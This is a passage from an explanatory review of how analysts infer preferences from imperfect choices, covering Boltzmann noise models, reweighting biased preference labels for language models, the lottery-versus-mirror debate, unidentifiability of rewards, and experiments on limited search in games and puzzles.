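Supporters of the Boltzmann model can respond by estimating β instead of assuming it. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) do this in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. In a calibration phase, they give a person a known goal, see how well she pursues it, and choose the β that best fits her behaviour. They then use that β to infer unknown rewards.

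In the two-shop example, an analyst could ask the shopper to get from the station to the better shop. If she succeeds in 30 of 100 attempts, the best-fitting non-negative β is zero. The analyst then gives her ordinary trips from the station no weight and infers the right preference from her trips that start at the square. This repair discards the misleading data, so it needs other data to infer the preference from.

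Ghosal and colleagues tested the method on simulated people in grids with 1,000 candidate rewards. When the people discounted the future too heavily or cared mainly about the most intense moment of an experience, fitting β produced inferred rewards that led to better decisions than the usual default of β = 1. Fitting β made little difference when the people were too optimistic or pessimistic about chance events. An observer who knew the true bias often did much better than one who fitted β.

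They also found that a close fit does not guarantee that the inferred preferences are correct. For very short-sighted people, with a discount factor of 0.1, a Boltzmann model could reproduce the behaviour closely, but it did about equally well with any of the rewards sampled, so the observer could not tell which was the true one.

If an analyst has to guess β, Ghosal and colleagues recommend guessing low, because the probability that the model gives to a mistake under the true reward falls exponentially as β rises. In the two-hypothesis example, an analyst who sees only the station trips and assumes a β ten times smaller has a log loss of 12 nats on the true hypothesis instead of 118. The lower β makes the analyst less sure of the wrong hypothesis, but the odds still favour it by about 130,000 to one.

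The evidence from real people is limited. Seven volunteers moved through a grid with slippery controls and also answered questions about which of two paths was better. A fitted β improved the inferences from their demonstrations but made no difference to the inferences from their comparisons, which they answered almost perfectly. In simulations with the same β for both kinds of feedback, comparisons were more informative than demonstrations at low β, which suggests that asking for comparisons is another remedy. A comparison also gives the person only two options to consider, so there is less for her to overlook.

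In May 2026, Horter and colleagues extended the idea to the labels used to train language models. Their method of giving suspect labels less weight sets a separate β for every comparison. If the language model that judges the labels puts the probability of bias at D, then

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − D)))

The parameter t is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply β falls. With t = 0.5 and k = 10, for example, a label with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98 and one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02. The judge looks at the chosen answer as well as the question, so an annotator who avoids a well-known trap keeps her full influence.

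Because β is never negative, the method can reduce a label's weight to zero but cannot treat the label as evidence for the opposite preference. If three of four annotators prefer the biased answer, the correct answer scores higher only when its one label has more than three times the weight of each biased label.

Horter and colleagues compared training with a fixed β and training with a separate β for each label, using questions that covered 29 biases. Before this training, the model answered 42.4% of the questions correctly. When the training labels favoured the biased answer three to one, it answered about 2% correctly after training with a fixed β and 67.6% after training with separate ones. When the labels were evenly split, it answered 47.9% correctly with a fixed β and 82.7% with separate ones.

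Horter and colleagues built each pair from a correct answer and a biased one and set the proportion of biased labels themselves, without annotators. They chose t and k using questions with known answers, and used 20 examples of each bias to correct the judge where it was wrong more often than right. The gains depended heavily on how well the judge recognised each bias. Compared with a fixed β, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four where it did little better than guessing.

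This is a serious limitation if annotators err because they stop reading too soon. To notice a mistake on the second page of a fluent answer, the judge has to do the checking that the annotator skipped. Letting a language model decide which human judgements to discount also risks paternalism, as Horter and colleagues acknowledge. They defend this practice for biases that psychologists have documented over many years. There is no such record to show whether a preference for short answers, for example, is a bias or a taste.

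### Lotteries without risk

The same ambiguity affects one of the best-known findings in economics. People tend to overvalue a small chance of winning money and undervalue a large one, and the pattern reverses for losses. Many economists attribute this to attitudes to risk, as in prospect theory, where people give too much weight to small probabilities and feel losses more strongly than gains.

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tested whether the pattern appears without risk. Participants saw a description of 100 boxes, for instance 10 containing $25 and 90 containing nothing. In the lottery version, they would receive the contents of one box picked at random. In the other version, which Oprea calls a mirror, they would receive the average of all 100 boxes, which is $2.50. Oprea measured how much participants valued each version by having them choose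 between it and a series of fixed amounts. Because the mirror always pays $2.50, valuing it at any other amount is a mistake.

The 184 participants in the main experiment overvalued mirrors with a few full boxes and undervalued mirrors with many, the same pattern as with lotteries. Across the tasks with only gains or only losses, the pattern was 97% as strong for mirrors as for lotteries. Apparent loss aversion was 80% as strong for mirrors, although the mirrors could not produce a loss at the relevant prices. People with a stronger pattern for mirrors also tended to have a stronger one for lotteries (a correlation of 0.62).

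If Oprea is right, an economist who infers a taste for long shots from lottery choices makes the same mistake as the analyst who infers a dislike of alleys. The participants may have used a rough rule because working out a value takes effort. The results hardly changed with four boxes instead of 100, so hard arithmetic does not seem to be the cause. With students and five times the stakes, the pattern weakened for both lotteries and mirrors. The pattern was then 82% as strong for mirrors as for lotteries, and loss aversion was 54% as strong for mirrors as for lotteries.

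Critics think the participants were confused. *Decisions Under Risk Are Decisions Under Complexity: Comment* (Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues, 2025) re-analyses the data and finds that 75% of participants made at least one error on the comprehension questions. The other 25% mostly valued mirrors correctly and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Simonsohn adds on the blog Data Colada that 21% of participants valued a 10% chance of $25 more than a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments.

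Simonsohn also explains how random answers could produce the pattern. The price scale ran up to $25, so someone answering at random would give about $12.50 on average. Suppose a third of participants answer at random and the rest value every mirror correctly. The average answer is then $5.83 for a mirror worth $2.50 and $19.17 for one worth $22.50. The group appears to overvalue small shares and undervalue large ones, though no participant has either bias.

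In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) argues that the critics' result depends on using medians. Among participants with no comprehension errors, average mirror valuations still deviated from the correct values in the direction of prospect theory, and lottery and mirror valuations were still correlated. Oprea also points out that the comprehension questions were meant to train participants, whose error rate fell sharply as they went along.

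But neither the averages nor the correlation rules out random answers. Random answers pull averages towards the middle of the scale, and someone who answers lottery questions at random probably answers mirror questions at random too. *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility of Preference Elicitation Mechanisms* reports that 55% of participants valued a mirror with 90 boxes of $25 less than one with 10 such boxes, and attributes most of the mirror pattern to random choices by these participants. The others gave values much closer to the correct ones.

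A cleaner test offers a straight choice, such as $2.50 or a 10% chance of $25, because random answers then push the results towards an even split rather than the pattern prospect theory predicts. The results so far conflict. George Wu, one of the critics, found large differences between lotteries and mirrors, according to Data Colada, while Oprea cites an experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which choices were nearly identical for the two.

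The evidence therefore does not show that risk attitudes in general are mistakes, and the answers of the participants who understood the task best give reason to doubt that they are. But nobody in the dispute treats the mirror valuations as preferences. An economist who fitted a utility function to them without a suitable error model would infer preferences that the participants do not have, whether the valuations come from rough rules or random answers.

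### When the choice of model barely matters

The error model often makes little difference. If the shopper always started from the square, the Boltzmann and budget models would both give a preference of 2.94. If she also started from the station but found her way through the alleys 95% of the time, the pooled Boltzmann estimate would be 2.55. The better shop would then seem to be worth 25 extra minutes of walking instead of 29, a difference that would matter in few applications.

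An analyst who only needs to know which shop she prefers can tolerate much more frequent search failures. Even with only the station trips, the Boltzmann model ranks the shops correctly if her search succeeds more than half the time. In the simulations by Freedman and colleagues, the median regret was zero for every kind of mismatch, because the robot's best route was often the same under the wrong reward as under the right one.

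The choice also matters little for forecasting under unchanged conditions. The pooled Boltzmann model is wrong about each starting point, but it correctly predicts that the better shop will get 62.5% of the shopper's visits as long as she keeps starting equally often from the square and the station. That is enough for the shop's owner to decide how much bread to order, and similarly stable conditions may help route planners fitted to real drivers. If the council puts up signs in the alleys, the owner needs the budget model, which predicts that the shop's share will rise to 95%. The pooled model predicts no increase, so an owner relying on it would not order more bread.

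## Telling limited search from random error in choice data

An analyst with 200 trips to the two grocers could not tell whether the shopper disliked the alleys or kept getting lost in them. Another 20,000 trips from the same two starting points would not help. This problem is general and affects models of limited search as much as models of random error. Experimenters have made some progress by recording more than final choices.

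### Any reward fits some planner

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the analyst knows the environment and can already predict what a person will do in every situation, so watching the person for longer would add no information. The analyst must then split the person's behaviour, π, into a reward R and a planner p that turns R into π.

Any reward will do. Suppose the planner ignores the reward and always returns π. A driver with this planner takes the main road home whether she loves it, hates it or doesn't care. Few people would believe in such a planner, and the usual way to exclude far-fetched explanations is Occam's razor, which favours the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward. Their argument that this does not help has three steps:

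1. Take any planner and reward that fit the behaviour. Adding one short instruction, "run the planner on the reward", turns a program that describes the pair into a program that describes the behaviour. The shortest description of the behaviour is therefore at most slightly longer than that of the simplest pair that fits.
2. A short addition to the description of the behaviour gives a far-fetched pair. One example is the planner that ignores rewards, with a reward of zero for everything. Another is a planner that takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else.
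3. These far-fetched pairs are therefore almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits, so a preference for simplicity cannot exclude them.

Simplicity also fails to distinguish a reward from its opposite. Suppose the sensible explanation is that the driver wants to get home quickly but compares only the first stretch of road. An analyst can reverse both parts and say that the driver wants to get home as late as possible but picks the first stretch that serves this goal worst. Both explanations predict the same route, and the reversal makes the program only two minus signs longer. A navigation app based on the reversed explanation would look for the slowest way home.

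The argument applies only to programming languages in which the extra instructions are short, and someone could design a language in which the sensible pair has the shortest description. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but don't prove, that the sensible pair is more complex than the far-fetched ones, because it has to specify every bias in detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

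To separate the planner from the reward, an analyst has to assume something about one of them that the behaviour does not reveal. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption. They argue that people must share some of these assumptions, since people often agree about what others want and where others go wrong. The Boltzmann model and a search budget are both normative assumptions, and the Boltzmann model excludes the reversed driver by requiring β to be zero or more. An experimenter who pays participants in cash assumes that they want more money, and can then study their planner. Without any such assumption, whatever a helper does, some reward fits the person's behaviour and makes the helper's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

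### Any choice fits some search

Suppose a person has a fixed ranking of the options, examines them one at a time and takes the best one she has seen. Caplin and Dean (2008) point out in *Economic Insights from “Neuroeconomic” Data* that these assumptions are compatible with any record of final choices.

Say someone chooses tea when the menu is tea or coffee, and coffee when the menu is tea, coffee or juice. If she considers every drink, no fixed ranking explains both choices. But if any drink is good enough for her and she stops at the first one she notices, she may have noticed tea first on the short menu and coffee first on the long one. An analyst who can't see the order of search can explain any choice from any menu this way, whatever the chooser's ranking.

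Limited search can also explain random choices. A Boltzmann chooser with β = 1 picks an option worth 2 over an option worth 1 in 73% of decisions. Someone who takes the first option she notices will do the same if she notices the better one first 73% of the time. Caplin and Dean note that H. D. Block and Jacob Marschak pointed out in 1960 that nobody can tell from ordinary choice data whether a person's preferences vary or only her order of search.

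An assumption about the order of search solves part of the problem. Masatlioglu and Nakajima could infer preferences from final choices because they assumed that the analyst knows where a shopper starts. Caplin and Dean (2011), in *Search, choice, and revealed preference*, work out what a satisficer does if every order is equally likely. Suppose she considers a score of 7 good enough for a flat. If the flats on offer score 3 and 5, she looks at both and always takes the 5. If they score 7 and 9, she takes whichever she sees first, so she takes each half the time. A Boltzmann chooser with β = 1 takes the better flat 88% of the time in both cases, because the scores differ by 2 each time. An analyst could tell the two choosers apart from their final choices, but only if the flats come up in random order, and few shops or websites present options that way.

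Caplin and Dean's solution is to record provisional choices, meaning what a person would take if she had to stop at that moment. In the search model, she always chooses the best option she has seen so far, so a switch from coffee to tea means that she has seen both and prefers tea. Switching back to coffee would contradict the model. Caplin and Dean prove that provisional choices fit the search model exactly when the preferences they reveal never form a cycle, such as tea over coffee, juice over tea and coffee over juice.

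An analyst can learn even more about a satisficer from her provisional choices. If she moved on from a drink, it was not good enough to make her stop searching. If she settles on the same drink from another menu, she must have examined everything on that menu and found nothing better.

### Three explanations for low giving

Language models present the same difficulty. In one of the games that Abels and colleagues used, a language model and a scripted partner each receive 10 tokens per round and decide how many to contribute to a public good. Each contributed token returns less than one token to the giver but more than one to the two players together. Abels and colleagues point out that a low contribution could mean that the model gives little weight to the partner's earnings, that it looks only one step ahead, or that it discounts future gains.

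Suppose each contributed token leaves the giver 0.5 tokens worse off after the return and gives the other player 0.8. If the partner copies the model's previous contribution, a token given now also brings the model 0.8 in the next round. A model that maximizes only its own earnings will therefore contribute in every round but the last if it plans ahead, and keep everything if it considers only the current round. It will also keep everything if it plans ahead but multiplies next-round gains by less than 0.625, because the discounted gain is then below 0.5.

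With a partner who always contributes the same amount, a selfish model does best by keeping everything, however far ahead it plans. An analyst who knew only the average contribution across many partners could not tell which explanation was right. Low giving would not prove selfishness either. A model that gives 30% of its weight to the partner's earnings and 70% to its own will still keep its tokens if it considers only the current round, because the weighted gain to the partner from giving (0.3 × 0.8) is less than the weighted loss to itself (0.7 × 0.5).

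Changing the game helps to separate these explanations. A selfish model that plans ahead should contribute more when a partner who contributes a fixed amount is replaced by one who copies the model's contributions, but a short-sighted model should not. If the benefit to the other player rises from 0.8 to 0.9, a model with a discount factor of 0.6 will start contributing to the copying partner, but a model based only on the current round will not.

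Abels and colleagues created 500 scenarios for each game, with one to five rounds and a range of partners whose rules they disclosed to the model. They estimated preferences, discounting and planning together, so that any remaining ambiguity would widen the range of plausible preferences. Their estimation model also includes a Boltzmann β, but they do not claim to know whether the variation it captures comes from misjudging actions or choosing inconsistently among them.

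### Recording provisional choices

In *Search and Satisficing*, Caplin, Dean and Martin used the idea of provisional choices in an experiment. The options were amounts of money, so they could assume participants wanted the largest. To make the largest hard to find, they wrote each amount in words as a string of three or seven additions and subtractions. Each menu had 10, 20 or 40 amounts.

In an ordinary version of the task, 22 students took as long as they liked and were paid according to their final choices. They failed to choose the highest amount in almost 38% of rounds and lost an average of $3.12 per round, or 17% of the maximum. The error rate was 7% when they chose among ten short calculations and 65% when they chose among forty long ones.

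Another 76 students did the version with provisional choices. They could change their selection as often as they liked for up to two minutes, and the computer then paid them the amount they had selected at a random moment, which they learned only afterwards. They therefore had an incentive to keep the best amount found so far selected at all times. These students missed the best amount 44% of the time on average, compared with 34% in the ordinary version, averaged the same way. A time limit alone raised the error rate to about 40%. The rest of the increase may reflect a weaker incentive to keep searching, since a late discovery was less likely to count.

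Participants rarely switched to a smaller amount. When the calculations were short, 94% to 97% of their selections were worth at least as much as the one before, compared with 82% to 86% when the calculations were long. These figures hardly changed with the size of the menu, although participants missed the best amount far more often on large menus. Most of the extra mistakes therefore seem to come from amounts that participants never examined, rather than from misjudging the ones they compared.

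To test satisficing, Caplin and colleagues estimated a "good enough" amount for each type of menu. People's decisions to stop or continue searching matched the rule of stopping once they found at least that amount, and not before, in about 86% of observations with short calculations and 78% with long ones. Arbitrary decisions would match it 50% of the time. A fixed search time did not fit the data, because people who found a large amount straight away stopped early.

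Caplin and colleagues also fitted a rival model in which participants examine every amount but misread each one by a random error. The errors follow an extreme-value distribution, so this is the Boltzmann model with a separate β for each type of menu.

| Amounts on the menu | Operations in each | Estimated "good enough" amount | How often participants missed the best | How often the random-error model misses it |
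|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | $9.54 | 11% | 8% |
| 20 | 3 | $11.18 | 26% | 20% |
| 40 | 3 | $15.54 | 38% | 25% |
| 10 | 7 | $6.36 | 47% | 32% |
| 20 | 7 | $9.95 | 59% | 38% |
| 40 | 7 | $10.84 | 81% | 44% |

The random-error model predicts fewer mistakes than participants made, even with the large errors needed to fit their choices. For menus of 40 short calculations, the estimated errors have a standard deviation of about $3.50, while the average amount was only $4. If participants had misread amounts that badly, they would also have switched to smaller amounts more often than they did.

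The order of search also affected how well people chose. About half of the participants tended to work from the top of the screen to the bottom, and they did worse when the best amount was near the bottom. In another experiment that mixed calculations of different lengths, people also tended to examine the short ones first. An analyst who did not know what the options were worth could easily mistake this habit for a preference for short calculations.

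This is good evidence for limited search in a task where examining each option takes effort. But the rival model was pure noise, and Caplin and colleagues did not fit one that combined limited search with misreading. Their satisficing model also contains some noise, since the "good enough" amount varies randomly with a standard deviation of $1. Participants also departed from the theory of optimal search by demanding more from larger menus. In that theory, the best standard depends on the cost of searching, not on the number of options. An analyst therefore can't calculate someone's standard from the task alone and has to estimate it from her behaviour.

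### Showing the same choice twice

Provisional choices are less useful when people decide quickly between two options. An experimenter can instead present the same choice twice without telling the participant. Wang and Wilson (2026) did this in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, where 65 students played games with two slot machines.

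In each game, the experimenters dictated the first four plays, so they controlled which payouts a participant saw. The participant then made one or six free choices. Several minutes later, another game repeated the same four plays and payouts. Participants saw about 65 such pairs of games on average, and Wang and Wilson compared the first free choice in each pair.

Suppose someone plays each game twice and picks the machine with the lower average payout in 30% of games. If something about the payouts, such as a high payout on the last play, always leads her to this choice, she will make the same choice both times. If she instead has an independent 30% chance of picking the worse machine each time, her two choices will differ in 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of pairs. The real participants changed their choice between repeats of a game more often than the first explanation predicts and less often than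 the second predicts.

Wang and Wilson then fitted a model with two kinds of noise in the difference between the machines' values. One kind is the same both times a game appears, and the other changes each time. The repeating noise accounted for about 14% of the variance, with a 95% interval of 5% to 29%, and the changing noise for the other 86%.

They describe the 14% as a lower bound on the share of variability that the stimulus determines, and the 86% as an upper bound on the random share, because the model treats anything that differs between the two showings as random. This includes where a participant happened to look and what she remembered from an earlier game, even if her choice followed strictly from it. The fitting method also underestimates the stimulus's share. In simulations, it recovered only 68% of the true standard deviation of the repeating noise, and a rough correction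 would raise the share from 14% to about 26%. But "at least 14%" is not a statistical guarantee, because the interval around the estimate extends down to 5%.

Limited search can produce a high random share, because Wang and Wilson count a faulty calculation as random noise if the fault varies from one showing to the next. For example, someone doing a limited search might imagine a few possible payouts and pick the machine that does better in them. She will probably imagine different payouts the second time, so her choice may change. The repeating share could instead come from any stable taste or rule that the model leaves out, such as a habit of returning to the machine that paid out last.

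Some of this variability may not be error. A participant with six free choices left can benefit from trying the machine that looks worse, because what she learns can improve her later choices. Both kinds of noise were larger in games with six free choices than in games with one, and they grew in about the same proportion. Wang and Wilson point out that giving less weight to the observed payouts would have this effect. In the Boltzmann model, that would be a lower β, and an analyst could mistake useful exploration for carelessness.

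### Where the noise enters

Repeated choices help an analyst estimate how much a person's behaviour varies, but not at what stage the variation arises. Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Noise in Cognition*, distinguish computational noise from sensory noise, which affects what a person perceives, and from selection noise, which they call response noise.

They describe an experiment by Drugowitsch and colleagues (2016) that separated the three. Participants saw one or more tilted patterns, each of which gave some evidence about which of several categories was correct, and had to combine this evidence to choose a category. The three kinds of noise should affect their choices differently:

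- If a participant misperceives a tilt, the mistake changes the evidence for every category together.
- Computational noise affects the running total for each category separately after each pattern, so it builds up. If each pattern adds a variance of 1, eight patterns add a variance of 8.
- Selection noise enters once at the end, so its size does not depend on the number of patterns.

Drugowitsch and colleagues found that computational noise explained almost all of the departures from perfect inference. They also repeated some trials exactly and found that about two thirds of the computational errors were random. The rest recurred, as if participants were consistently using a slightly wrong method.

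The results contradict the idea that people know the right answer and slip only when they act on it, but they are consistent with the Boltzmann formula, which also follows from Gumbel noise in the perceived values. If the results are right, however, we should expect more errors when a decision requires more steps of thought, and a fixed β does not allow for this.

Choices between gambles also suggest that selection noise is not the whole explanation. According to Sanborn and colleagues, people who face the same two gambles again reverse their choice about 25% of the time if the average payoffs are similar, but far less often if one gamble clearly beats the other. For example, anyone who prefers more money should choose a 15% chance of £30 and a 10% chance of £10 over a 10% chance of £30 and a 15% chance of £10. In two studies of such pairs, people were inconsistent only 2.4% and 5.5% of the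 time, although the average payoffs in the example differ by just £1.

Sanborn and colleagues favour the explanation that the way a person values money varies between occasions but always ranks the clearly better gamble first, so her choice does not change. People may instead notice which gamble is better without valuing either, in which case they are consistent because the problem is easy.

Acerbi, Vijayakumar and Wolpert (2014), in *On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference*, looked for the sources of error in a task that required no memory. They showed 24 people a line of 100 dots, described as children standing in a courtyard. One child, chosen at random, had thrown a ball straight ahead, but not very accurately. Participants saw where it had landed and had to guess who threw it. The best guess depends on both the landing point and how closely the children stand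 in each part of the line.

Acerbi and colleagues fitted 24 models, each with a different combination of errors, to about 1,200 guesses per person. In the best model, participants misjudge how the children are spread out, vary in how they use the resulting probabilities, and occasionally lapse. Adding errors in seeing where the ball landed did not improve the fit.

Two simple sampling models did worse. In one, a participant imagines a single possible thrower, drawn in proportion to the probabilities, and guesses that child. In the other, she averages the positions of several imagined throwers. Vul and colleagues suggested that people often decide from one sample, but the first model's failure is evidence against this, at least for this task. Most participants chose likely positions more consistently than they would have from single samples.

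But the winning model is compatible with sampling. In that model, the probability of guessing a position is proportional to the probability that it is correct, raised to a power κ. This is the Boltzmann formula with β = κ and the logarithm of that probability as the value. Acerbi and colleagues show that two processes produce almost exactly this curve. A person could work out all the probabilities but have random noise distort them, or she could draw a limited number of samples and make the guess that does best against them. Even with a known goal and over a thousand guesses per person, they could not distinguish noisy calculation from limited sampling, and they do not commit to either.

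### Noise as a form of search

Sanborn and colleagues propose that much of what researchers call noise comes from the way people search. When a problem is too complex to solve exactly, the brain considers one hypothesis at a time and moves at random to others nearby. Someone looking at a blurred photograph might first think of a cheetah and then consider a leopard. She switches if the leopard is more probable, and switches half the time if it is half as probable. With enough time, she will consider each possibility in proportion to its probability. If she has to answer quickly, her answer will depend on which hypothesis she started with and which alternatives she happened to consider.

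Different kinds of noise can produce nearly identical choices between two options, so Sanborn and colleagues rely mainly on repeated estimates. In one experiment, a participant tried to press a key every three seconds, 1,000 times in a row. Errors in such experiments are related even across long stretches of time, which would not happen if they were independent draws from a bell curve. Most changes between successive estimates are small, but a few are much larger than a bell curve would produce, and large changes tend to follow other large changes. A sampling method that takes small steps and occasional long jumps produces similar patterns.

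People's estimates of probabilities also vary as if they were counting samples. If someone bases each estimate on ten independent samples, their estimates will have a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points when the true probability is 50%, and about 9 points when it is 90%. People repeatedly estimated the chances of events such as rain on a random day in England, and their estimates varied most for events where their average estimate was near 50%. Bell-curve noise of a fixed size produced a flatter pattern.

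If this account is right, random variation can be a sign of limited search. People become less predictable when they are distracted or short of time, and Sanborn and colleagues suggest this is because they draw fewer samples.

Sanborn and colleagues acknowledge several gaps in the evidence. They had not yet applied their model to choices based on preferences or to the tasks that provide the best evidence for computational noise, such as the one with tilted patterns. The sampler may produce jumps as large as people's only if it draws from a distribution in which extreme values are common. In that case, the search method would explain only part of the pattern. Their models of price predictions still include a little response noise.

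The noise could also come from small random errors that accumulate over a chain of calculations, or from people using a different rule of thumb each time. Sanborn and colleagues reply that these theories have yet to explain why the noise takes its particular form. That is a reasonable challenge, but some of the patterns come from tasks such as timing key presses, where changes in attention or movement might matter more than any search through hypotheses.

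If errors in real decisions also persist from one occasion to the next, analysts should draw weaker conclusions from repeated behaviour, whatever the cause of the errors. The usual likelihood multiplies the probabilities of separate choices, which assumes that each error is independent of the last. If a shopper who happens to think of one shop on Monday tends to keep thinking of it all week, her five trips there are weaker evidence of a preference than five independent choices would be.

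### Random or not, and search or not

Whether an error is random is a separate question from whether it comes from limited search. All four combinations are possible:

| | Makes the same mistake each time | Varies from one occasion to the next |
|---|---|---|
| **Limited search** | A driver compares only the first stretch of road every day | A shopper looks at phones in random order and stops at the first one that is good enough |
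| **Complete search** | A driver compares every route but wrongly believes that one of them is always congested | A diner compares every dish and then presses the wrong button |

An experimenter can learn about random error by having a person make the same choice repeatedly, but to learn about limited search, she has to record how the person searches or change how hard the best option is to find.

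We can't always tell from repeated choices alone which option a person prefers. Suppose a person can go left for 2 now or right for 5 later. She would rather have the 5, but her search reaches the later payment in only 20% of her decisions, so she goes left 80% of the time. If she faces the choice twice and searches afresh each time, her two choices will differ in 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of pairs. A Boltzmann chooser who knows about both payments might prefer going left because he dislikes waiting. If the difference in value multiplied by β is 1.39, he also goes left 80% of the time, and his choices also differ in 32% of pairs. Both people choose at random in the sense that Wang and Wilson measure, even though they prefer opposite options.

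## How far ahead people plan in games and puzzles

Games make it easier to tell limited search from other causes of error, because the experimenter knows what the players want. A player who leaves a winning square empty almost certainly did not want to lose. The experimenter can also make the best move harder to find, limit thinking time and record where players look. The experimenter must still determine whether players miss good moves because they look too few steps ahead, judge positions erratically or don't notice what is on the board.

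### A model of four-in-a-row

Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, studied a game on a board of 4 by 9 squares. Two players take turns placing pieces, and the first to get four in a row wins. Beginners learn the rules in a minute, but the game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions, far too many to search exhaustively. The model is the one that Holton and colleagues later applied to patients with brain lesions. The simulated player chooses a move as follows:

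1. **It overlooks part of the board.** Before searching, it misses each pattern, such as a particular three-in-a-row, with a fixed probability. A pattern it misses stays invisible until it has moved.
2. **It scores positions.** The heuristic value counts pairs, threes and fours that could become or already are a winning line, and adds something for pieces near the centre. Its own patterns raise the score and the opponent's lower it. Every score also includes a random error with a standard deviation of 1.
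3. **It follows the most promising line.** It scores all the legal moves, discards those that fall too far below the best, and then looks at the opponent's replies to the best one.
4. **It revises its estimates.** It assumes that the opponent will choose the most damaging reply, and replaces its first estimate of the move with the value after that reply.
5. **It stops at random.** After each round of search, it stops with a fixed probability and plays the move that now has the highest value. Very occasionally it plays a random move instead.

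Suppose a player estimates that two moves are worth 2.3 and 1.8. The player explores the first and finds an opponent's reply that cuts its value to 0.3, so the player switches to exploring the second. Had the player stopped searching one round earlier, they would have played the first move and faced that reply.

The model is close to the Boltzmann formula when the search is short, although none of these steps uses that formula. A player who stops after one round picks the move with the highest noisy score, which is Thurstone's 1927 model with some patterns missing. If two moves' scores differ by 1, the player picks the better one 76% of the time, compared with 73% for a Boltzmann chooser with β = 1. The later rounds make this a search model, so removing them directly tests whether search explains anything that noise does not.

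Van Opheusden and colleagues ran that test on 40 people who played one another without a time limit. They fitted the model to each person separately, and it predicted 40.8% of the moves held back from the fitting. They also compared it with 22 alternatives, most of which removed or replaced one component. The predictions depended on three components: the pattern-based scores, the search beyond the first round and the overlooked patterns. So neither noisy judgement of the next position nor search by a player who overlooks nothing was enough. The researchers describe their model as a simple representative of those with these three components, so the comparison supports search in general more than this particular way of searching.

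The fitted model also predicted choices in other tasks, though less well. In another experiment, 40 people played against the computer and then chose between two moves in positions selected to be difficult. Fitted only to their games, the model correctly predicted 58.6% of these choices, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Skill, time and better moves

To study learning, van Opheusden and colleagues had 30 people play over five sessions. They measured planning depth as the length of the best line of play in the simulated player's search. Depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, and the players overlooked fewer patterns. The players also moved faster, so they were not searching deeper merely by thinking longer.

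The players gained about 90 points on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights. The weights players gave to the patterns became slightly worse, which lowered their rating by about 7 points. Among 1,000 users of a phone app who had played at least 100 games each, planning depth again rose and oversights fell with experience. These users' weights also improved, perhaps because they started out worse.

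If fitted depth measures the amount of thinking, it should rise when people have more time. In another experiment, 30 people played with limits of 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, and fitted depth was about 0.6 moves greater at 20 seconds than at 5. But they did not play better with more time. According to the model, they also overlooked more patterns, which cancelled the benefit of deeper search.

That explanation is a little odd, since one would expect people to notice more when they aren't rushed. The experiment may also have been too small to show an improvement. If depth and rating were related as they were in the learning experiment, an extra 0.6 moves of depth would raise a player's rating by about 20 Elo points, which is less than the standard error of the change in rating, about 24.

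Chess provides much more data. *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2025) examines two positions that had each come up more than 12,000 times on the website Lichess. In one, a chess program chooses the same move whether it searches one step ahead or fifteen. In the other, the fifteen-step search finds a different move, which raises the chance of winning by about 15 percentage points. The games ranged from one minute per player to fifteen minutes with extra time for each move.

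Players with more time thought for longer, especially in the second position. They also found better moves in that position, although the improvement soon levelled off, and weaker players gained the most. In the first position, extra time made no difference to move quality, as limited search predicts.

If more time simply raised β, players would choose better moves and also agree with one another more. Kuperwajs and colleagues found that the spread of moves across all players stayed about the same with more time, even where the moves improved. This is weak evidence against a rising β, because players choose their own time limits, so fast and slow games attract different players. Among the stronger players, moves in the second position did become more alike with more time.

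Kuperwajs and colleagues suggest that the chess players, unlike the four-in-a-row players, may have improved because they badly wanted to win and so made fewer careless oversights. There were only two positions, so the contrast may also reflect which ones were chosen.

### What the search model missed

A model that predicts 40% of moves may be poor or nearly as good as any model could be. To find out which, two of the four-in-a-row researchers and a colleague trained neural networks on moves from almost 11 million games on the phone app (*Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*). Each network receives the board and gives a probability for each square, without any built-in theory of how people think. The researchers trained 25 networks of increasing size, until larger ones stopped predicting better.

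The best network predicted 41.7% of new moves, and the search model predicted 34.9%. On average, the network assigned the person's move about 1.35 times the probability that the search model did. Even the network failed to predict more than half of the moves, but the search model still missed a good deal of what could be predicted.

The researchers then looked for positions in which the two disagreed most:

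- Many people open in a corner, especially the top left, which has no strategic advantage. The search model starts near the centre.
- The search model often ignores an opponent who is about to win. A blocking move creates no pattern of its own, so it gets a low score and the simulated player discards it before looking at what happens next. People don't make this mistake systematically.
- People sometimes extend or block lines that no longer have room for four pieces.

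Adding a separate weight for immediate threats fixed the second problem and closed about a tenth of the gap. Adding a weight for the useless lines gave no further improvement.

The corner openings come from neither a failed search nor random error. An analyst inferring preferences could fit them perfectly by wrongly concluding that people enjoy corners, and could similarly mistake the useless lines for a taste for making rows.

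Moves that the network fails to predict are also not necessarily random. Its input includes the board but not who is playing, how long they have thought or which lines they considered. Two people who search the same board but stop at different points may play different moves, and the network cannot distinguish this difference from noise. Its accuracy therefore estimates how well moves can be predicted from the board alone, but doesn't show how much of the remaining variation comes from limited search and how much from selection noise.

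### Playing a game for the first time

Collins and colleagues studied beginners using 121 board games, nearly all of them new to the more than 1,000 participants. The games resemble noughts and crosses but have different boards and rules. In some, diagonals don't count, and in others, the first player to complete a line loses.

Their simulated player looks one step ahead and gives each move a score:

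score = 2^(own line) + 2^(blocked line) + 2^(closeness to the centre)

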